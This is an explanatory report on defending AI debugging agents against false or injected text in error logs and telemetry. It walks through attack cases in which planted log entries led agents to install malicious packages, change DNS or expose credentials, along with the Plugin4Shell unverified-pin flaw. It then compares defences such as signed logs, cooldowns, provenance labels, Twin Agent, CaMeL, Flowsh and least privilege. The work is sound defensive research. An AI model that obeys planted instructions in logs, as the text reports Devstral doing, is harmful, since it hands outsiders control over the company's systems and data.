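This toy hash would be useless in practice because "Ring Please Twice" has the same letter total as "Please Ring Twice". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. These functions also take little compute. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system, Agent Flight Recorder, that chains records of an agent's actions. It detected edits, deletions and reordering in artificial workloads. Chaining added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event.

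### A false entry that passes every check

Suppose a customer types a confident but false explanation of the theatre's printing problem into the name field. The booking program rejects the input and logs an error that includes it. The theatre's server signs the log entry and adds it to the chain, and another company keeps a copy of the latest hash.

A developer then asks an agent to fix the printer, and the software around the agent first runs all its checks. The signature came from the theatre's server, the chain is unbroken, and the booking program matches its pinned hash and has an L3 build record. These results are all correct, but the explanation the agent then reads is false.

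Provenance and integrity checks establish which program recorded the text and that nobody has changed it since. The customer wrote the text before the program recorded it, so these checks don't establish who wrote it or whether it is correct. A signature from the customer would prove who wrote the explanation but not that it is correct, because an honest customer can be wrong about a printer.

Marking a log as verified could even make an agent more likely to follow injected instructions if it took the mark as an endorsement. In LogJack, Devstral already treated an instruction's presence in a log as approval, though Shah didn't test whether signing the log would strengthen that tendency.

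The AIOpsDoom attack did not require access to edit existing logs, so protection against editing would not have affected it. The theatre still has reason to protect its logs, because an intruder who could edit them could plant any text or remove evidence of a break-in.

| Control | Effect on the customer's false text | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated submission | None, because the booking program is genuine | Keeps out events from unknown senders |
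| Pins, verified provenance and waiting periods | None when the agent reads the text | Can block a package that the agent then tries to install |
| Signed and chained logs | Preserve the text exactly | Give investigators a record they can rely on |
| Origin recorded for each field | Marks the text as the customer's | Lets software treat it differently from the program's own words |

### Keeping out forged events

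Authenticated submission means a monitoring service accepts events only from senders that prove who they are. It suits a company's own servers, which can keep a key secret. In an old forum thread, *Sentry Public DSN using Raven Java client*, the advice was to use a public key only in browsers and a fuller, private one everywhere else. But the person asking was writing a desktop application, and a key inside a program that customers install doesn't stay secret either.

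Sentry lets the theatre create several keys, so it could use one in customers' browsers and another on its ticket server, where outsiders never see it. In *Getting server errors from a server I don't own*, a forum user asked about unfamiliar events, and someone replied that they would be more worrying if the key had never appeared in a browser. A false event sent with the server's key would suggest that somebody had stolen the key.

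Separate keys protect an agent only if it can tell which events came through which key. The theatre could separate the events by sending browser and server events to different Sentry projects and connecting the agent only to the server project. This would keep strangers' reports from reaching the agent, but it would also block reports of real crashes in customers' browsers. If the seat map failed on one kind of phone, the agent would have no error reports to work from.

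Stricter checks on browsers can also lose genuine reports. The theatre could accept reports only from customers who have logged in, but it would then get none from people browsing without an account, or from anyone whose browser crashes on the login page. It could pass reports through its own server to limit how many each visitor sends. But that server might be down when customers have the most crashes to report, and it still couldn't distinguish a real crash from an invented one.

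Sentry also lets each project set a list of approved websites and rejects reports that don't come from one of them. As a user pointed out in *Client-side logging and security*, this check relies on what the sender says about itself. It helps against accidents and stray traffic but doesn't authenticate the sender.

Authentication would have made the forged Sentry and Datadog events harder to send. It would not have prevented Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, in which Cloudflare's firewall accurately logged a request it had blocked.

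### Checking the package an agent wants to install

A provenance check at installation could have stopped the package in Tenet's tests on Sentry users, but only if the company installing it had decided which sources to accept. A list of approved projects would have rejected the package, but a rule that required only a valid attestation might have let it through.

An approved list would not have stopped the malicious TanStack packages, because they came from the right project through its usual workflow. SLSA notes that a monitor could have flagged the two workflow runs that published the packages, because both ended in failure. TanStack's own tests had found a problem, but by then the attackers had published. SLSA also suggests rebuilders, independent parties that build the same source code on their own machines. A rebuilder wouldn't have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so its copy would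 have differed from the malicious one.

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a simpler control that blocks any release that is too new. Attackers who take over a popular package often lose control of it within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attacker who tricked a maintainer into giving up login details and, in September 2025, published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The malicious versions stayed up for about two hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a routine update.

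The evidence for waiting is fairly good. In a separate survey of package managers, Nesbitt (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. Datadog Security Labs found that waiting even one day would have stopped the malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library, from spreading. A one-day wait would also have blocked the unauthorized Cline release, which Cline replaced after eight hours.

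However, Dependabot's wait applies only to updates it proposes. An agent that runs an install command bypasses it, so the company has to set a wait in the package manager. Nesbitt found that npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript offer one, as do the three major Python installers. The developers of Go and several other tools were still discussing it. Many tools also allow exceptions for urgent fixes or trusted packages, and a company would have to prevent the agent from changing those settings.

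Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install a new release depend on others to install it first and discover the problem. That is partly true, but security companies scan new releases without waiting to be attacked, and GitHub relies on these scanners as well as on maintainers and researchers. The objection is stronger for a package aimed at a few companies' agents. Few other people would install it, so three days without a reported problem would be weak evidence that it was safe.

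A waiting period for new releases also can't prevent one of the AIOpsDoom remedies, downgrading to an old version with known flaws, because a release from years ago satisfies any waiting period.

A plugin for a coding agent can pin the address of an MCP server, but the server's answers can still change without a commit, a review or a CI run (Red Hat, 2026). This limitation matters more for telemetry. A pin on the theatre's connection to Sentry wouldn't control what the next error report contains.

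### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Plugins add tools or instructions to a coding agent and run with its user's permissions. To keep later changes from reaching users, marketplaces usually review a plugin at one commit and pin that commit's hash. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that made this pinning unreliable in four popular coding agents. AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills, a similar kind of add-on, through takeovers of their repositories.

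According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code without the user clicking anything, and the installation would appear to have followed the pin. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin installed months earlier could turn malicious.

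A company could review a plugin, approve one commit and write the correct hash into its settings, and the agent would still run whatever arrived. The agent didn't compare the approved hash with the identifier of what it received, although it could have obtained both. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully fix this because the agent itself resolves the pin into files, so the check has to happen there.

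AIR reported the flaw in June and published its finding on 17 September. By then, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot's client software. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. The finding helps AIR's business, because AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says were unaffected. The "millions of agents affected" in the title are agents that had the flaw, and AIR reports no attacks on them.

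Four companies made the same mistake, which suggests that it is easy to assume a declared control works. Cline's safer publishing method had a similar gap, since npm still accepted a release made without it. For this reason, SLSA's L2 requirements call for the user to verify that the provenance is authentic. Likewise, a program must check a signed log entry's signature before the agent reads it, or an altered entry will reach the agent like any other.

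### Finding the cause afterwards

Hash chains are most useful after something has gone wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that the software around a model add a record to the chain whenever information moves, such as when the agent reads a tool result, saves a memory or takes an action. Each record would contain hashes of the text, labels for its source and trust level, and links to the earlier text it came from. If the theatre found a strange package on a developer's machine, an investigator could follow these links from the install command back to the error report that led to it.

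The paper tests this on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as planted text whose stated source is false. It compares the proposed records with a log of tool calls and with the records that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, specifies for AI systems.

| Records kept | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's records for AI systems | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
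| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Proposed records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between pieces of text, the last figure falls from 98.3% to 48.3%. The researchers built the proposed records to expose the same kinds of fault they then introduced, so a high score was likely. Their results show that ordinary logs omit information an investigator would need, but they don't show how well the proposed records would work with live agents in a real company.

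### Recording who wrote each field

None of these controls records who supplied each part of a log entry. AIOpsShield works around this by testing in advance which fields an outsider can reach. A more direct method would be for the program to note the origin when the text comes in and keep that note attached. The theatre's printing error might then look like this:

`message: expected first name and surname, got {name}`
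`name: Please Ring Twice (origin: customer, booking form)`

The record keeps the programmer's words and the customer's words in separate fields, and the agent can still read the name that caused the fault. The theatre could sign the whole record so that the signature covers the origin as well as the text.

The label has to come from software that handled the text when it arrived. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes to start labelling when a tool result reaches the agent. By then, the theatre's program may have combined the customer's words with its own. The labels can be no more detailed than the information Sentry passes on, which depends on the program that sent the event.

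OpenTelemetry's records for AI systems would be a natural place for such labels. According to the paper, they already include times, component roles and tool call identifiers, but not how far to trust a source or how sensitive its data is. The proposed records could travel through existing OpenTelemetry tools, so companies wouldn't need a separate system. But these records describe the agent's own work. Ordinary application logs would need matching labels, which programmers would have to add wherever their code puts outside text into a message. Third-party libraries that produce an error as one finished sentence would be harder to change.

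Sentry could label each browser crash report as a whole, according to the key used to submit it. This would separate public reports from the company's own but would not identify false ones.

Labels also have to be kept outside the text they describe. The paper cites a study of a simple provenance check that relied on a statement of origin inside the tool's output. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having the software match each result to the request that produced it, so planted text could no longer serve as evidence of its own origin.

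Labels can also disappear in summaries, which would matter in a relay like the one from Seer to Cursor. In another study cited in the paper, agents merged their stored memories, and in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, a claim survived but lost the limits its source had placed on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that followed.

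If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one customer's name can cause an entire investigation to be marked untrusted. The paper suggests summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim. Either would preserve more useful detail than a single warning covering the whole summary.

Even when untrusted text is perfectly labeled, the agent still has to decide how to use it, because the text is sometimes right. The three words in the customer's name did cause the printing fault. The agent's software has to let the model use that clue in a diagnosis without letting the customer control what the agent does next.

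## Keeping untrusted log text from driving an agent's actions

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a computer scientist at MITRE, proposed rules for protecting computer systems from bad data. The rules share the principle that low-integrity data should not determine high-integrity actions. Biba used "integrity" to mean how far a system can trust something, so even an unaltered log entry has low integrity if a stranger wrote part of it. Several recent agent designs apply this principle, and companies can get some of the same protection by limiting what an agent can do.

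### What Biba's rule would demand of a debugging agent

The strictest version of the Biba integrity model forbids a program from reading anything less trusted than itself, so a trusted debugging agent couldn't read untrusted error logs. A milder version lets the program read anything but lowers its trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The agent could then read those logs, but it would be untrusted from that point on.

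| The theatre's agent reads | Level of the text | Agent's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | 1 | 1 |
| The booking program's code | 1 | 1 |
| An error report containing a customer's name | 0 | 0 |
| The theatre's own list of server settings | 1 | 0 |

The settings can't raise the level again, because the customer's words are still in the model's context and may affect how it interprets the settings. From the third row on, the agent is not allowed to install a package or change a server. If the theatre counts its source code as trusted, the agent can't repair the ticket printer either.

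Followed literally, the rule would have stopped agents from acting on planted text in all the cases so far, but it would also have stopped them from fixing anything. In practice, designers have to work out how far they can relax it.

### One agent reads and another acts

One approach splits the work between two models. A model without powerful tools reads the untrusted log text, and a second model, which never receives that text, uses the tools to act.

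*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 232 bug-fixing tasks based on real GitHub issues, with instructions planted in the issue descriptions. When the two models could not communicate at all, no attack succeeded, but the agent also fixed no bugs, because the model that could edit the code had no way to learn what was wrong with it.

Some designs let the reading model pass on answers of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Hu and colleagues argue that such a list is hard to draw up in advance when the untrusted text mixes relevant and irrelevant details. In their own design, the reading model follows the other's progress and can send it a hint of up to 100 characters before each step. For the ticket printer, an 83-character hint would be enough:

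`Printing fails when a customer's name has three words. Check how the name is split.`

A detector inspects each hint and blocks suspicious ones. The length limit relies on the researchers' observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. They don't claim to have proved this.

They also ran AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools for jobs such as office work and banking.

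| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Complete separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

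Twin Agent's lead in bug fixing is only about three tasks, so it is best read as no loss in performance. The design costs about twice as much to run as a single agent. When the researchers attacked it using knowledge of how it works, they succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). They repeated each of those 11 tasks five times without another success, but they still count any success as a security failure.

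The bug-fixing result covers only some of the text that a debugging agent reads. The planted instructions were in the issue description, and both models had access to the output of the commands that the acting model ran. A company worried about build output would have to send that through the reading model too. The tests also measured whether the agent carried out a planted instruction, not whether it accepted a false explanation, which can fit into 100 characters.

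### A plan made before reading

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design in which one model first writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted data. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

This works well when the steps are predictable. If the theatre's manager asks an agent to email the seating plan to the address in a producer's last message, the planned steps are to find the message, extract the address and send the file. Text in the message can change the address but can't add a step, and the policy can block sending private files to an address taken from an untrusted message.

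Debugging is less predictable. In Sentry's example of the slow checkout, the trace led through the payment service to a database in a third system, a route nobody could have planned from the words "fix the checkout". Hu and colleagues likewise object to planning first, because software agents have to revise their theories after each result.

Published accounts disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says it performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it completed half as many AgentDojo tasks. They had cut its retries from ten to three to save computing time, but they put the original result at about 35%, so the cut explains little of the gap.

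### Tracking taint through the agent's work

Taint tracking lets an agent change its plans as it learns, and restricts only the actions that untrusted text could have influenced. CaMeL tracks taint for the values in its plan. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two other systems, FIDES and RTBAS. FIDES labels messages and tool results, and can keep a result in a variable that the model doesn't see. RTBAS uses a model to judge which earlier text an action depends on, and it stopped every targeted attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with a small loss in completed tasks. But a model that makes this judgment has to process the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

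Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Taint is harder to track in a shell because one command can start several programs and read many files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that observes what a command reads instead of predicting it.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and gives it the agent's current trust level. If the command reads an untrusted file or web page, the level drops. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then either applies them or asks the user. It can't undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

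In the configuration the researchers tested, a command influenced by untrusted text can change files without approval only in the project folder and a temporary folder. A network request needs no approval if the agent has read only trusted text, or if the recipient is allowed to see everything the agent has read. The theatre's agent could therefore read the customer's name, edit the printing code and run the tests without asking. If a false report led it to install a package elsewhere on the machine or send private files to an unknown server, Flowsh would ask first. The package in Tenet's Sentry tests would probably have triggered at least one request for approval.

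Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 tasks such as managing email and sorting software issues. They also built 19 attacks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as the model has read the planted text. The "perfect approver" in the table is a simulated person who refuses every action that an attack has influenced and allows everything else.

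| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, no approver | Tasks completed, no approver | Tasks completed, perfect approver | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent only | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

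Flowsh's record of zero successful attacks is stronger evidence than a model's zero in LogJack because Flowsh doesn't rely on the model to resist an attack. It does rely on correct labels, so if a company labeled its error tracker as trusted, Flowsh would let a forged report through.

The result most relevant to debugging is not visible in the averages. Repairing a company's private code from its error reports combines untrusted data with private data, and without an approver Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs of this kind. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public data. A perfect approver raised the number of completed runs combining untrusted and private data from 6 to 21.

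Flowsh did better on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It completed 61.8% of them without an approver, compared with 77.9% for the permissive sandbox. But the researchers labelled the files in those tasks as trusted and public at the start, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform when reading text from strangers.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Some less demanding measures limit what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Nobody has tested these measures by rerunning the attacks, except for some of GitInject's defences, so the table gives judgments based on the published accounts.

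| Measure | What it would probably have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | The DNS change in Tenet's Cloudflare test, and the suspected route into Cline | A false diagnosis that an engineer acts on, as in AIOpsDoom |
| No credentials within the agent's reach | The theft of cloud credentials in the Datadog test | The DNS change, which used an authorized connection |
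| No outbound network access | The package downloads in the Sentry and Datadog tests | Changes through services the agent is allowed to contact |
| Checks on commands | Unknown packages and the extra permissions in LogJack | Harmful changes that look routine |
| Human approval | Any action that the person refuses | Any action that looks right to the person |

Some of the agents had permissions their tasks didn't need. Cline's bot had to read and answer issues, which doesn't require shell access. Similarly, someone who only wants an agent to review requests that Cloudflare blocked doesn't need to turn on the connection that lets it make changes.

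Help Net Security's *Pipelock* says that an agent with shell access, keys in its environment and an open internet connection can leak a credential through one bad tool call. The tool it covers puts a checkpoint between the agent and the network. Another kind of tool adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent, so the agent can use a service without holding its key. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, points out that these tools handle web requests but not other connections, such as those to databases. Keeping the key from the agent also doesn't prevent misuse of the access the key provides.

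Command checks have become easier to add. According to Resilient Cyber, the major coding agents now offer hooks, which let a company's own software inspect an action before it happens. Sage, an open-source tool, uses hooks to check commands, web requests and file changes (Help Net Security, *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents*). IronCurtain turns a user's plain-English rules into a policy, then allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person (Help Net Security, *IronCurtain*).

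These checks differ from a warning in the agent's instructions because separate software enforces them. Many projects have only the warning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

### When the proposed fix looks right

Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve something they should have refused.

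Planted telemetry could fool even an attentive person when the same attacker supplied both the reported cause and the proposed step, because the two fit together. In Tenet's Cloudflare test, for example, the false finding was about DNS and the agent proposed a DNS change.

An approver therefore needs evidence from outside the explanation. Flowsh can provide some by showing a command's effects, such as the protected files it would overwrite and the private data it would send out. For a DNS change, the most useful fact would be that the recommendation came from a blocked request by an unknown visitor.

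Fewer approval prompts should also help. In 39 of the 45 attack runs that reached the model, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself. But the simulated approver never made a mistake, so these tests measure how often a person would be interrupted, not how well they would decide.

### What companies do now

Coding agents typically ask for approval before running terminal commands, opening files outside the current project or deleting files, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Some also offer a sandbox. Kim and colleagues based their standard sandbox on two of Claude Code's profiles. It protects critical settings files and limits network access to common destinations, such as GitHub and package registries. Three attack runs got through, all of the same attack. Because the sandbox allows access to package registries, a company would still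 need an approved list or a waiting period to control what the agent installs.

Tenet's free configuration for Claude Code and Cursor, agent-jackstop, is stricter. SC Media reports that it blocks outbound network access, requires approval for every command, and stops programs the agent starts from reading credentials. It also tells the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, but this kind of warning failed in Tenet's own tests. SC Media gives no measurements of how well the tool works. Requiring approval for every command is likely to be its most tiresome feature. On Terminal-Bench, the permissive sandbox made 9.7 approval requests per completed task when it had to ask about everything it couldn't guarantee, compared with 0.4 for Flowsh.

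Sandboxes can fail too. Tenet found a flaw in Claude Desktop's that let data out, and Anthropic fixed it before Tenet's talk in August.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that responds to security alerts without letting the model write commands. The model can choose only from six kinds of action: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It supplies a detail such as the address, and ordinary software checks the detail's form and builds the command from a template. A log entry may influence which action the model chooses, but it can't introduce a new command.

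The system also passes text through a proxy, where a model looks for injected instructions. This raised detection of 200 hostile inputs from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable when a person will review the result anyway. The researchers took the hostile inputs from general collections of harmful requests and embedded them in text resembling logs, so the 94.5% is weak evidence that the proxy would notice a plausible false diagnosis.

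In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for human approval and none of which ran. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the attacking address. Four would have blocked an address where the scenario called for disabling a user, and one would have stopped a process but named an invalid target, which the software would have rejected. An action from the approved list can still hurt the wrong person, as the forged entries for fail2ban showed. The list also has no action for editing code, and the researchers accept that patching a program would need a longer list or a person's approval.

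Cloudflare (2026) takes a related approach in *Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare*, published on 7 October. Its agents analyze customers' security alerts and give recommendations to human analysts. The system collects evidence by fixed rules, separately from the model's reasoning. This should make it harder for a hostile entry to steer what the system collects. The evidence can still contain an attacker's words, so the analyst needs to see it alongside the recommendation.

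### The objection that debugging needs the text

An engineer could fairly object that these defences restrict the text that explains the fault. AIOpsShield, for example, would hide the three-word name that broke the ticket printer. The more cautious designs also leave many tasks unfinished. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the version that labels only the agent treats all shell output as untrusted, and it completed 21.3% of Terminal-Bench without an approver.

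One reply is that Biba's principle concerns what text can cause, so an agent may read all of the text if something else limits the agent's actions. Without an approver in either case, Flowsh completed nearly three times as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the cautious version because it tracked what each command had read. Twin Agent's results suggest that the acting model often needs very little of the original text.

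With either reply, someone still has to vouch for the repair. When an agent writes a file after reading untrusted text, Flowsh labels the file untrusted, along with any later commands that read it. The theatre's new printing code would therefore be labelled untrusted even if it had no flaws.

For many bugs, though, the agent can check the clue without trusting whoever supplied it. For example, it can create a test customer with a three-word name and see whether printing fails. Hu and colleagues found that their acting model could usually verify hints this way and find the real bug, even when the hints were malicious. It is harder to quickly test a planted claim that an older version of the booking server would be safer. A developer who can't test such a claim should ask who wrote it before approving the change.
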